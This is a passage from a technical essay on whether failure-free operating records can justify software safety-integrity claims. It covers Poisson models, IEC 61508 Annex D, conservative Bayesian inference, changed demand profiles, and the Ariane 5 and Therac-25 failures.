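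The waiting times for a single fault can follow almost any pattern. But if there are many faults, each rarely triggered and independent of the rest, their combined failures approach a Poisson process. In such a process failures arrive at a constant average rate, and the time since the last failure gives no information about when the next one will come. If fault i causes a failure every a_i hours on average, the overall rate is

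$$\lambda = \sum_i \frac{1}{a_i}$$

Grigelionis proved the theorem in 1963. Schäbe and Braband compare it to the central limit theorem, by which the sum of many small independent influences tends towards a normal distribution whatever their individual distributions. A small, well-made program may have only one or two faults, too few to count as "many". But a failure-free record can be assessed with less theory. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that an assessor who cares only about the time to the first failure doesn't need to know how faults interact or hide one another.

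The conclusion still depends on several assumptions, and a supplier has to defend each of them.

The use must be stationary, meaning that the mix of inputs does not drift while the hours accumulate, and it must represent the use the claim covers. Some influences are missing from the logs because nobody suspects them. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a program whose developer assured the assessors that it did not depend on satellite positioning. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. Logs from years of good reception would not have revealed this dependence.

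Failures must also be independent, so that one does not make another more likely. Protection systems in nuclear plants often come close to this, because the software returns to the same initial state after each demand. Some memory is acceptable, as in Ladkin and Littlewood's example of a program that stores recent temperatures to detect a fast rise. They split the program into a part that calculates the rise and a part that acts on it, and the second part needs no memory of earlier demands. A program that carries a corrupted value from one demand to the next would violate the independence assumption.

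Failure-free operation counts only for the version that was run, and even a bug fix creates a new version. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and the only way they see to rule this out is to run the new version for a long time without failure.

Finally, somebody must observe every failure and record when each unit was out of service. In Ladkin's 2013 essay, an invented sensor fails because the buffer for its error log overflows. The log was supposed to be the evidence that the sensor worked, and Ladkin asks whether it would have recorded this failure. The arithmetic for a clean record assumes zero failures, so a single unnoticed one raises the factor from 3.0 to 4.7. A foundation model's wrong answers may go unnoticed too.

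### What Annex D makes of the model

Annex D of IEC 61508-7 (2010) turns this model into a table of the history needed for each SIL at 95% and 99% confidence. According to Analog Devices, the table requires 30 million hours for SIL 2 in continuous use at 95% confidence, ten times Ladkin's 3 million, because it uses the lower end of the SIL 2 band. One reason to use the lower end is that a component is only part of a safety function and should use only a fraction of the function's allowed failure rate, perhaps a tenth. A supplier with 5 million failure-free hours could thus claim SIL 2 by Ladkin's figure but fall well short of the annex's, so a claim should state the failure rate it supports as well as the SIL.

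The car industry's ISO 26262 uses the same mathematics with a confidence level of only 70%. This cuts the factor to 1.2 and the 30 million hours to 12 million.

Ladkin and Littlewood had heard from assessors that many developers want to look up their operating hours in the table and read off a SIL. IEC warns in the annex that only people "competent in statistical analysis" should use the techniques, but Ladkin and Littlewood complain that the annex contains less than a basic statistics course and doesn't explain what somebody has to establish before the table applies. They also find it odd that IEC 61508 sets a failure limit for the whole safety function but never requires anyone to demonstrate the software's share of it. They knew of very few cases where anyone had.

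Ladkin thinks IEC's description of the approach as "particularly appropriate" for qualifying operating systems is nearly the opposite of the truth. He imagines a client with 100 million failure-free hours on a real-time operating system, more than three times what SIL 3 needs at 95% confidence. The calculation assumes that failures follow a Poisson process, in which the chance of failure in the next few microseconds is the same at every moment. But for an operating system, that chance is practically zero just after start-up and practically one once an inevitable crash has begun.

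Ladkin concedes that somebody could probably get around this example, and the half about a crash that has already begun is weak. The model gives the probability for an observer who knows only that the system has survived so far. Telling that observer that a crash has begun adds information, which would invalidate the model for any deterministic program. The half about start-up is stronger, because operating systems accumulate state as they run. If the failure rate depends on the time since the last restart, a thousand one-hour runs are poor evidence about a thousand-hour run.

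Ladkin therefore suggests treating each run from start-up to shutdown as one trial, with everything the system received in between as a single input. Such an input almost never occurs twice. He concludes that the future use would have to reproduce this sparse set of past inputs, and cannot see how anyone would show that it will. This requirement seems too strict statistically, because a pollster can learn about a population without interviewing anyone twice, provided that the sample is random. It is still difficult to show that past and future runs are samples from the same distribution when there are so many possible runs and the record covers so few of them.

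Schäbe and Braband are more relaxed and think the assumptions need only be plausible and approximately true. They also think standards should set minimum requirements and leave assessors to enforce them. The disagreement matters less for a small sensor that resets after each reading, because both sides could accept a model for it. It matters more for an operating system, where the reliability claim depends mostly on the approximation.

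### The ceiling on what a record can show

Some industries need higher reliability than SIL 4 requires. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the requirement that critical aircraft systems fail less than once in a billion hours. Even at that rate, they calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Demonstrating this rate with the formula at 95% confidence takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of operation.

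They also put the problem in a way that needs no confidence level. Given that a system has run for t₀ hours without failure, how likely is it to run for another t? They take an observer who starts with no preference among failure rates. After t₀ clean hours, the plausibility of each rate r has shrunk in proportion to e^(−rt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over all rates, with these weights, gives

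$$P(\text{no failure in the next } t \mid \text{none in } t_0) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

A system that has run for time t₀ without failure has a probability of about one half of running for another t₀ without failure.

If one sensor has run for 300,000 hours without failing, there is about an even chance that it will fail in the next 300,000 hours, which is reassuring because that is another 34 years. If a thousand sensors accumulated those hours in twelve and a half days, there is about an even chance that at least one of them will fail in the next twelve and a half days. For the median time to the next failure to be a billion hours, an observer with no other knowledge must first see a billion hours without a failure.

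Knowledge beyond the failure-free operation itself can support a stronger claim, but the claim then rests almost entirely on that knowledge. Littlewood and Strigini consider an assessor who needs a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand. The assessor must essentially believe in the million hours before the test begins. They accept that people can disagree about how to represent an observer with no prior knowledge, but no choice closes a gap of several orders of magnitude. Classical statistics gives answers within about a factor of ten of theirs.

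A supplier can also fix faults as they appear and use a reliability growth model to extrapolate the improvement, but the returns diminish. Littlewood and Strigini applied such a model to test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. The faults that cause failures most often appear first, and developers remove them early. Each later fault takes longer to find, and removing it improves reliability less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

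Butler and Finelli (1993) reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They found that classical methods require impractically large amounts of testing and that reliability growth models do not remove the need for it. They also considered systems that run several separately written versions of a program. Multiplying the versions' failure probabilities gives a very low figure, but the calculation is valid only if the versions fail independently, and Butler and Finelli argued that no experiment can establish independence at such low failure rates.

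Such software may still exist. Bell's telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. The statistics limit what anyone can demonstrate about software's reliability before it has been in service for the required years.

### Starting from a few defensible beliefs

If a record is too short to support a claim alone, the assessor has to combine it with what else is known about the component. In Bayesian inference, the assessor first assigns a probability distribution, called the prior, to the possible values of the pfd, and then updates it with the record. The prior is the weak point because an engineer may be able to defend the statement that a sensor is probably very good, but can hardly defend an exact probability for every value between zero and one. If the assessor fills in the missing detail with a smooth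 curve chosen for convenience, the prior will include assumptions that nobody holds.

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) avoids this. The assessor states only a few beliefs, considers every prior consistent with those beliefs, and reports the lowest confidence that any of these priors gives. Bishop, Bloomfield, Littlewood and two co-authors introduced the idea in 2011. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) reviews a simple set-up that works well for the nuclear operator's sensor.

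Suppose the operator must show a pfd below 0.01, the limit for SIL 2. The assessor is 50% confident, based on what the supplier has disclosed, that the pfd is 0.001 or lower, and makes no other claim about it. The operator then tests the sensor on n random demands and sees no failures.

To find the worst prior, the assessor places the favourable half of the belief at exactly 0.001. This is the least reliable value that the statement allows there, and so the one that a clean test supports least. The other half goes just above 0.01. A sensor with a pfd of 0.5 would fail almost at once, so the most dangerous alternative is a sensor that only just misses the target and is hard to catch. Write θ for the initial confidence, ε for the better value and b for the required limit. The lowest possible confidence after n clean demands is then

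$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

After 300 clean demands, a sensor at 0.001 has a 74% chance of still having a clean record, and one at 0.01 has a 4.9% chance. The assessor's confidence rises from 50% to 94%. Other starting points give very different results:

| Initial confidence that the pfd is 0.001 or better | Lowest confidence in SIL 2 after 300 clean demands | Clean demands needed for 95% |
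|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63% | 569 |
| 50% | 94% | 326 |
| 90% | 99% | 83 |

The classical calculation required 299 failure-free tests. An assessor who starts with 50% confidence needs slightly more, and one who can justify starting at 90% needs far fewer. A supplier will want the assessor to start with high confidence because it greatly reduces the testing needed, so the evidence for that confidence deserves at least as much scrutiny as the test results.

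The assessor must also start with some confidence that the sensor is better than the target. If the assessor is only 50% confident that it meets the target of 0.01, then ε equals b, the two powers cancel, and confidence stays at 50% however long the tests go on. The worst prior then splits its probability between a sensor that just meets the limit and one that just misses it, and no test can distinguish them.

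### When demands are not independent

CBI as described still treats each demand as an independent trial. Salako and Zhao give reasons to doubt this independence. Inputs that cause failure often lie close together, so a plant that enters such a region may stay there for several demands. Worsening weather puts an aircraft's control software under growing stress. Successes can cluster too, for example when the tests happen to be easy.

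They model this with two numbers. One is the pfd, x. The other, λ, is the probability that a failure follows a failure (not the rate in the Poisson model above). If λ equals x, the demands are independent. If it is larger, failures come in clusters, and so do successes. To keep the overall pfd at x, a failure must follow a success with probability q = x(1−λ)/(1−x). The first demand succeeds with probability 1−x and each later one in a clean run with probability 1−q, so the probability of n clean demands is

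$$(1-x)(1-q)^{n-1}$$

When λ is 1, q is zero and the probability is 1−x for any number of demands. The system either fails throughout the test or never fails, so a million successes provide no more evidence of reliability than one.

Salako and Zhao illustrate how clustered failures weaken failure-free evidence, using a target probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.0001, the figure for the secondary protection system at Sizewell B. If demands are independent, a system that just misses this target has only about a 1% chance of handling 46,000 demands without failure. If failures cluster completely, so that the system fails on either every demand or none, the chance is 99.99% however many demands are tested.

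Salako and Zhao's assessors are only slightly sceptical that successive results are independent. They have 5% confidence that the results are positively correlated and 5% that they are negatively correlated, and they do not believe in complete clustering. Salako and Zhao calculated the outcome for three priors, all with an average probability of failure on demand of 0.0001. The initial confidence that the system meets the target was 60%, 63% and 83%.

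In all three cases, the conservative calculation and the usual one, which assumes independence, nearly agreed at first. As failure-free demands accumulated, confidence under independence rose towards certainty, while conservative confidence rose more slowly, peaked and then fell towards zero. The two stayed close for longest when the assessor started with 83% confidence. The paper proves that conservative confidence eventually falls whenever the assessor gives positive correlation a non-zero probability. Doubts about negative correlation made no visible difference.

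More success can eventually reduce confidence under these priors, which assume that no system is perfect. Even a system with a pfd of 0.00001, ten times lower than the target, has only about a one in 22,000 chance of surviving a million independent demands. The assessor's beliefs do not rule out systems that miss the target but whose failures cluster, so the conservative calculation assigns the 5% doubt to them. A long clean record is unsurprising for such systems, so they eventually become the better explanation for it.

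In practice, an assessor should investigate the fall. The test demands may have been easier than real ones, or the check that decides whether a response is correct may have missed some failures. Salako and Zhao's companion paper shows that in some scenarios an assessor is more confident after seeing a few failures than after seeing none. Isolated failures show that the tests can reveal faults and that the failures do not all occur together.

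The result is deliberately pessimistic, but an assessor can use evidence to make it less so. Evidence that the software resets between demands would reduce the doubt about correlation, although only complete certainty removes the eventual fall. Giving some probability to the software having no faults also helps, because a fault-free system can survive any number of demands. The paper's preliminary results suggest that the two calculations then agree much better. The model covers only the link between one demand and the next, so it does not represent seasonal patterns or software updates.

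### Predicting the next demands

An operator may care less about a bound on the pfd than about whether the system will work for the rest of its life. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, return to the case of independent demands. Given a few stated beliefs, they find the lowest probability that software will handle the next m demands without failure. Earlier work had solved special cases one at a time, but they give an explicit general solution, which also covers records with failures.

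One of Salako and Muhammad's examples requires a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands, or 46 years of service for a function that acts once a year. An assessor who uses a uniform prior, with every pfd equally plausible, needs 4,602 clean demands. A second assessor, who keeps only the probabilities that this prior gives to a pfd below 0.000001, between 0.000001 and 0.0001, and above 0.0001, needs 46,861. The tenfold difference comes entirely from the first assessor's assumption of a smooth distribution within each range, which no evidence supported.

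After two failures, the totals, including the failures and the earlier successes, are 13,855 demands with the uniform prior and 75,760 with the conservative method. Salako and Muhammad cite a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that, after a fault is corrected, it is more cautious to keep the whole record and assume the correction made no difference than to start again from zero, as a supplier might prefer.

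A single failure can invalidate a reliability claim if the assessor has stated very few beliefs about the pfd. If the assessor divides the possible pfd values into only two ranges, the worst-case probability of handling the next demands after any failure is zero, however many successes surround it. Salako and Muhammad argue that this is not too conservative, because the zero results from how little the assessor could rule out. To avoid it, the assessor needs evidence that the software is very reliable, and must express that evidence using at least three ranges of pfd values.

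Allowing for the possibility that the software has no faults also changes the long-term prediction. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, the probability of survival approaches zero as the future period grows. If the assessor gives some probability to the software being fault-free and it has not failed so far, the worst-case prediction instead levels off at the updated probability that it is fault-free. A single failure rules out that possibility, and the prediction again approaches zero as the period grows.

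## When does a record carry over to a new environment or system?

The calculations for a clean record predict more demands of the kind that produced it. To work out the pfd in a plant with a different mix, an engineer can sort the demands into classes, such as ordinary and extreme inputs, instead of considering each one separately. If class i makes up a share pᵢ of all demands, and the component fails on a fraction qᵢ of the demands in that class, then

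$$\text{pfd} = \sum_i p_i q_i$$

Suppose extreme inputs make up 0.1% of demands in the old plant, and the component fails on 1 in 100 of them but never on an ordinary input. Its pfd is 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000, which is in the SIL 4 band. The component has about a 74% chance of completing the 30,000 failure-free demands needed for a SIL 4 claim. In the new plant, extreme inputs make up 10% of demands, so the pfd rises to 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000, which is in the SIL 2 band.

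### A bound for a changed mix of demands

A buyer rarely knows which inputs a component fails on, but can still limit the new pfd by comparing the shares. Write pᵢ for a class's old share and p′ᵢ for its new one. Multiplying and dividing each term by the old share gives

$$\text{pfd}_{\text{new}} = \sum_i \frac{p'_i}{p_i}\,p_i q_i \;\le\; S \times \text{pfd}_{\text{old}}, \qquad S = \max_i \frac{p'_i}{p_i}$$

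The new pfd is at most the old pfd times the largest ratio of any input class's new share to its old share. In the example that ratio is 100, and the component reaches that limit because all its failures fall in the class whose share grew by that factor. If its failures had all come from ordinary inputs, it would be slightly more reliable in the new plant. A buyer who can't tell which inputs caused the failures has to assume the worse case.

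The bound loosens much less for a move in the opposite direction. If extreme inputs fall from 10% of demands to 0.1%, ordinary inputs rise from 90% to 99.9%, so the largest ratio of new to old share is only 1.11. A record from a harsh and varied plant therefore carries over almost intact to a mild one, while the reverse move may leave the record worth very little.

For demands that the old plant never produced, the old share is zero and the ratio has no finite value. The buyer then has to add the new plant's whole share of such demands to the bound, because the component might fail on every one. If 1% of demands in the new plant are of a new kind, the bound is at least 0.01, which is too high for SIL 2 however many old demands the component has handled.

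The derivation also assumes that the chance of failure within each class stays the same. A class such as "above 400 °C" may contain both slow and fast rises in temperature, and if the new plant has more of the fast ones, qᵢ changes even if the class's share of demands does not. Narrower classes make the assumption safer, but they leave fewer recorded demands in each class, and to define them the engineer has to know which differences matter to the software.

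### How many of the old tests still count

The bound above starts from a known pfd, but a supplier with a clean record has only an upper limit at some level of confidence. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, work out what happens to that limit when the mix changes. They have nuclear protection systems in mind, which must respond to several kinds of plant incident. Each kind forms a class, and testers of the computer-based system at Sizewell B ran 5,000 simulated demands to support its target of 0.001. If class i had nᵢ clean tests and will make up a share pᵢ of real demands, the limit on the pfd at confidence 1 − α is

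$$\max_i\left(\frac{p_i}{n_i}\right)\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

The logarithm is the familiar factor of 3.0 at 95% confidence. Tests without failures allow only a limited amount of unreliability, and the formula assumes the worst case, in which all of it is in the class with the most real demands per test. If the tests match the real mix of demands, the formula reduces to 3.0 divided by the total number of tests.

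Their example has 3,000 clean tests in five classes, with only six tests in the rarest. They then suppose that the rare class turns out to be 10 percentage points more common than anyone expected:

| Class | Clean tests | Share of tests | New share of demands | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% | 1 |
| 2 | 540 | 18% | 18% | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% | 51 |
| 4 | 720 | 24% | 24% | 1 |
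| 5 | 1,500 | 50% | 40% | 0.8 |

With the original mix, the 95% limit on the pfd is 0.001. With the new mix, the formula gives 0.051 and an exact numerical solution gives 0.040. Bishop and Povyakalo describe the loss as a drop in the number of relevant tests. All six tests in class 3 still count, but only enough of the others count to match the new proportions, so about 59 of the 3,000 remain.

A small amount of extra testing removes most of the increase in the limit. After 300 more clean tests in class 3, the worst limit is only about 2.3 times the original, because the same uncertainty would now raise the limit most in class 1. With 300 extra tests in every class, the original limit holds for any shift of up to 10 points. Smaller possible shifts require fewer extra tests. A tester with 50 very rare classes could guarantee five tests in each with at most 250 extra tests, on top of the 4,600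 needed to show a pfd of 0.001 at 99% confidence.

With this method, the nuclear operator can count the temperature sensor's failure-free demands in the chemical plants as evidence for ordinary conditions, and run laboratory tests on the fast temperature drops that those plants seldom produced. The method requires knowing how often each kind of demand occurred in the chemical plants, and a buyer may find that information harder to get than the test results.

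Bishop and Povyakalo criticise an earlier formula by Ehrenberger, which adds up pᵢ²/nᵢ over the classes instead of taking the worst ratio. For the example above, it gives a limit of about 0.006 (their paper prints 0.002), but the true limit is 0.040. An assessor who used it could accept a component that fails about seven times as often as the calculated limit.

A buyer who has the source code can classify by parts of the program instead of kinds of demand. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, compares how often each segment runs in testing and in operation. In one example, a program has three ten-line segments, one that always runs and two that are alternative branches. If 99% of test runs take one branch but operational runs split evenly, the limit on the failure rate rises about 17-fold. If test runs split evenly, the limit stays the same however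 operational runs split. Bishop calls this a "fair" test profile, one that exercises code in proportion to its length, but he expects loops and shared subroutines to make this impossible for most real programs.

Bishop's factor of 17 is an average that treats every line as equally likely to contain a fault. The later worst-case formula assumes the fault is in the rarely used branch, whose use rises from 1% to 50%, and gives a factor of 50. A buyer who doesn't know where the faults are should probably use the worst-case figure. Both calculations assume that a segment fails in proportion to how often it runs. Bishop concedes that this assumption can be challenged, because the values that reach a segment can change even if its share of runs stays the same.

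### Ladkin's sensor

Ladkin uses a hypothetical temperature sensor to show how a careful supplier can wrongly carry a record over to a new system. The supplier has sold the sensor for years and wants to use version 1.4 of its software in a new system with a SIL 1 requirement. A hundred units have run that version for up to a year, totalling somewhat over half a million hours without a dangerous failure. SIL 1 requires 300,000 hours without such a failure at 95% confidence, so the record looks long enough.

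One part of the hardware has to change because the manufacturer of the sensor's 8-bit peripheral chips has replaced them with a compatible 16-bit model. The supplier studies the manufacturer's proofs and tests and concludes that the new chips execute the old instructions exactly as the old chips did. The assessor accepts this conclusion. The software on the central processor is unchanged.

The earlier plants normally run at about 100 °C and 95% humidity. When something goes wrong, they reach 500 °C with caustic vapour for some hours, and the operators then shut the plant down and inspect the sensor. The new system reaches the same conditions for a few hours every day. Those extremes are within the sensor's specification, so the assessor judges the two uses sufficiently similar.

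The new chips tolerate the harsh conditions less well and report exceptions (error conditions) more often, sometimes four at once. The software can log and handle four simultaneous exceptions twice, but the third time the log overflows its buffer and the program stops. In the old plants, a shutdown always followed such conditions, and the restart cleared the buffer. In the new system, the sensor fails about once every two weeks, roughly 300 times as often as SIL 1 allows.

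The assessor missed this when judging the uses "sufficiently similar", but the statistician's condition that the inputs have an identical distribution would have ruled out the claim. That condition has to cover everything that reaches the software, including exceptions from the chips. The supplier had shown that the new chips would return the same result for the same instruction, but not how often they would raise an exception in hot caustic vapour.

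The strict rule would also reject a move from a harsh plant to a mild one, where the record loses little value. An assessor could instead ask for the largest ratio of shares, which gives a numerical measure of "sufficiently similar". Ladkin gives no shares, but suppose that 500 of the half million hours were spent in extreme conditions and that the new system spends three hours a day in them. The share rises from 0.1% to 12.5%, a ratio of 125, so about 4,000 relevant hours remain. At 95% confidence, they show only that the failure rate is no higher than one every eight weeks. That is far short of SIL 1, so the assessor would have rejected the sensor.

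The sensor fails four times as often as even this corrected limit. Classifying demands by temperature and humidity leaves out the two causes of the failures, the new chips and the missing restarts. A third burst of exceptions since the last restart had never occurred in the old plants, so the record provides no bound for that class of demand. Somebody could have defined the class beforehand only if they had suspected a problem with the buffer.

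### Ariane 5

The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket on 4 June 1996 is a real case of a demand that could not have arisen in the old context. The most direct account is the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), which the heads of the European and French space agencies commissioned within days of the accident.

Ariane 5 had two inertial reference systems, units that measure the rocket's position and movement. Their design was practically the same as on Ariane 4, especially the software. About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, the back-up unit failed to convert a 64-bit number into a 16-bit integer because the number was too large. The software raised an error and shut the unit down, as its specification required. The active unit ran the same program on the same data and shut down a twentieth of a second later. It then sent diagnostic data to the main computer,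 which treated the data as flight measurements and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened, and the rocket broke up.

The number that overflowed depended on horizontal velocity, which built up five times faster on Ariane 5 than on Ariane 4. On Ariane 4, the number could not reach the limit in the time available. In the formula, the share of demands that exceeded the limit was zero for Ariane 4 and one for Ariane 5, so more successful Ariane 4 flights would not have shown whether the software could handle them.

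The code that failed aligned the measuring platform before launch. It kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that an Ariane 4 countdown could restart quickly after a late hold, a feature launch teams had used once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need this feature. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board presumes that the engineers kept it because they thought it unwise to change software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

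Earlier engineers had found seven variables at risk of overflow and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that these values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. That was true on Ariane 4 for horizontal velocity, one of the three. But the project partners agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody checked the assumption against the new trajectory, and no test used that trajectory. The Board says a ground test with simulated accelerometer signals would have exposed the fault.

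The Ariane 5 project had planned to include the real inertial reference units in its simulations of the whole flight, but decided against it in 1992. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board accepts the technical reasons, such as the limited precision of the test signals, but sees "a definite risk" in treating the units as validated by separate qualification or by their use on Ariane 4. It also criticises the wider habit of assuming software is correct until a fault is shown, and recommends assuming software is faulty until it is shown to be correct.

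### Therac-25

The important change in the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine was to the hardware around the software. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the history from lawsuits and the files of US and Canadian regulators. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had earlier built the Therac-6 and Therac-20 with a French company. Both were versions of older machines that could work without a computer. The computer made them more convenient, but independent circuits and mechanical interlocks still prevented a dangerous beam.

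AECL based the Therac-25 software on the Therac-6 package and reused some routines from the Therac-20. But the Therac-25 relied more on its computer for safety than the earlier machines did and lacked some of their interlocks, and six known overdoses followed.

After the accidents, a fault behind two overdoses in Tyler, Texas, was also found in the Therac-20. It had caused no injuries there because the interlocks limited its effects. Create Digital, an engineering magazine, describes a fuse in the Therac-20's interlock that would blow when the error occurred. A hospital that replaced the fuse would probably not have suspected the software.

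This kind of change does not show up in the shares of demands at all. To include it, one can add a factor hᵢ for the chance that nothing else prevents harm when the software fails on class i:

$$P(\text{harm per treatment}) = \sum_i p_i q_i h_i$$

A record of injuries measures the whole product. On the Therac-20, interlocks kept hᵢ close to zero, so the absence of injuries was compatible with almost any value of qᵢ. Once AECL removed the interlocks, hᵢ rose sharply, and operators could have harmed patients without changing how they used the machine. A buyer reusing software therefore needs a record of the software's own errors, including those that another part of the system caught.

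AECL relied on past use to some extent. In its March 1983 safety analysis, it assumed that extensive testing on a simulator and in the field had reduced programming errors, and it excluded any remaining errors from the calculation. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹. Leveson and Turner found no justification for this figure.

Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a property of the system in which software runs, and that extensive use alone is not a reason to expect reused or commercial software to be safer. They think it may be safer in many cases to rewrite the software with a clean and simple design. However, a rewritten program has no record of its own and may contain new faults. Their advice is most convincing for programs like the Therac-25's, which one person wrote over several years with very little documentation.

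Schäbe and Braband use the same two accidents as examples, citing Wikipedia for both. They describe the mechanism of the Ariane failure correctly, but other parts of their account need correcting. They count 116 Ariane 4 missions up to 2003, but only the flights before June 1996 could have supported a claim for Ariane 5. The alignment code ran for only about 40 seconds after lift-off, so even 116 flights would have given it about 77 minutes in the air, not 116 hours. They also attribute the reduced testing to a proven-in-use argument, but the Board's list of reasons for the 1992 decision does not include previous use.

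For the Therac-25, they count each treatment as an hour of operation. If the 50,000 treatments without an overdose were counted as separate trials instead, they would show with 95% confidence that the chance of an overdose was below 6 in 100,000 per treatment. On their assumptions, the six accidents happened in roughly the next 50,000 treatments, a rate about twice that limit, so their argument that the record was too short depends partly on the unit they chose. They also leave out the interlocks and the earlier machines, which are the main reason to treat the Therac-25 as a case of failed transfer.

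### When the new situation is probably no worse

Assessors often don't know the shares of demands but still have good reason to think a new situation is no worse than the old one. Regulators also use this idea. A new medical device can reach the US market if it is "substantially equivalent" to an existing one, and French railway law requires a changed system to be at least as safe overall as before. Littlewood and Wright (1996), in *Reliability Prediction of a Software Product Using Testing Data from other Products*, noted that assessors usually combine such evidence informally.

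Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, apply conservative Bayesian inference to the problem. In their simplest case, the assessor knows that the old system's pfd is exactly p and has confidence c that the new system is no worse. The expected pfd of the new system is then at most

$$c\,p + (1-c)$$

The second term appears because the assessor has not said how bad the new system might be if it is worse, so the limit has to allow for the worst case, in which it always fails. With p at 0.001 and c at 95%, the limit is 0.051. Nearly all of that comes from the 5% doubt, despite the old system's excellent record.

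Even modest testing helps a great deal, because a system that always fails will fail its first test. After 100 failure-free demands on the new system, the conservative method lowers the limit on the expected pfd from 0.051 to about 0.0012, close to the old system's 0.001. This is probably the most useful result for someone who wants to transfer a record. The record and the tests complement each other, since the tests exclude a disastrous system and the record makes a mediocre one unlikely. The calculation assumes that the assessor knows the old pfd exactly and can defend the 95%.

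Littlewood and colleagues also warn that an apparently cautious shortcut can give too optimistic an answer. An assessor who is certain that the new system is better might use the old system's probability distribution as the prior for the new one, and update it with the new test results. Suppose the old system was equally likely to have a pfd of 0.01 or to fail every time, and the new one has a pfd of 0.01 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. After ten tests without a failure, the old prior rules out the bad case and gives an expected pfd of 0.01. But a system with a pfd of 0.1 can pass ten tests, so the bad case is still quite possible for the new system, and the expected pfd is 0.035.

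In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) treat proven in use as one example of a "no worse than" claim. They think one could reasonably call the strict rule "too Draconian". A small change means that old and new demands no longer come from the same statistical process, but small changes seldom reduce reliability very much. The old record should therefore still count as evidence, though it is hard to say how much.

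Their examples show where the confidence might come from. If engineers tested a system with a larger share of the demands it is most likely to fail on than it will meet in service, its pfd should be lower in service than in the tests. Likewise, a commercial controller might move to a plant with fewer of the input sequences that usually cause such products to fail. In both cases some doubt remains, because the engineers could be wrong about which inputs are hard. Salako and colleagues show that two similarly worded beliefs can support quite different claims, and that some additional evidence does not raise the final confidence at all. In earlier work on autonomous vehicles, they found that experience in one environment can greatly reduce the failure-free distance a vehicle must drive in the next.

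### When a bug fix makes a new component

The question of whether a record carries over also arises when the program is corrected but the plant stays the same. On the strict view, which Schäbe and Braband also take, the corrected program usually counts as a different component and starts without a record. This gives a supplier who wants to keep a record a reason to leave known faults in place. The Ariane engineers' reluctance to change working software may have been a mild form of this.

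The Therac-25 shows why the strict answer matters in practice. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL blamed a faulty microswitch, changed it and told users that the machine was safer. Leveson and Turner record that the machine in Yakima, Washington, received the modification that September and overdosed a patient in December. Repairing one flaw after another did not make the machine safe. An analysis of a fix depends on a correct diagnosis, and AECL had diagnosed the wrong fault.

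Ladkin asks the same question about the supplier of his sensor. The supplier corrects the logging fault, analyses the effects of the change and calls the result version 1.5. Version 1.5 cannot inherit the record of version 1.4, which the failures have "disproven in use". The plant is also harsher than before, and nobody knows how many similar faults remain.

But fortunately for the supplier, the part of the program that processes temperatures is separate from the part that keeps the log. The temperature part is unchanged, and the supplier still has its full specification and some formal proofs that it meets it, while the logging part is new. The impact analysis shows that the two parts do not interfere harmfully with each other, and the assessors accept version 1.5 for SIL 1 on this evidence. Version 1.5 then builds up half a million clean hours in the harsh conditions.

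An assessor can use conservative Bayesian inference to estimate how much credit such a case deserves. Suppose the assessor is 95% confident that the old version had a pfd of 0.001 or less, and 95% confident that the fix made nothing worse. In the worst case the two 5% doubts add up, which still leaves at least 90% confidence that the new version has a pfd of 0.001 or less. The new version then needs 83 failure-free demands to reach 95% confidence in SIL 2, compared with 299 without that prior confidence. The old record reduces the testing needed by almost three quarters, even though it is not a record of the new version.

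The 95% figure for the fix needs its own evidence. Salako and colleagues would look at how often past fixes in similar circumstances had reduced reliability, taking into account how complex the system is and how the supplier approves changes. A supplier that keeps good records of its corrections can make this estimate. Confidence should be higher if modules are clearly separated and lower if the fix touches shared memory or timing.

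Ladkin considers another form of credit, for a customer who wants version 1.5 at SIL 2 when the supplier has only half a million of the 3 million clean hours it needs. Software on fixed hardware moves from one internal state to the next, and the same steps recur far more often than the same complete history. If the supplier can treat this as a Markov process and estimate from its logs how likely each step is to follow another, it might calculate the chance of a dangerous failure without waiting years for more data. Ladkin leaves open whether the supplier could sign a contract on that basis.

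His own example gives a reason to hesitate. The buffer in version 1.4 overflowed only on the third burst of exceptions, so the first two would have looked like harmless steps in the log. The method would have predicted the failure only if the supplier had included the space left in the buffer in the program's state.

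## How do medical-device standards control software of unknown provenance?

Under IEC 62304, the standard for medical-device software, manufacturers who reuse a component have to record exactly what they are using, check its known defects and consider what happens to the patient if it fails. They don't have to show that it will rarely fail, as engineers try to do with a proven-in-use argument.

### From uncertain pedigree to unknown provenance

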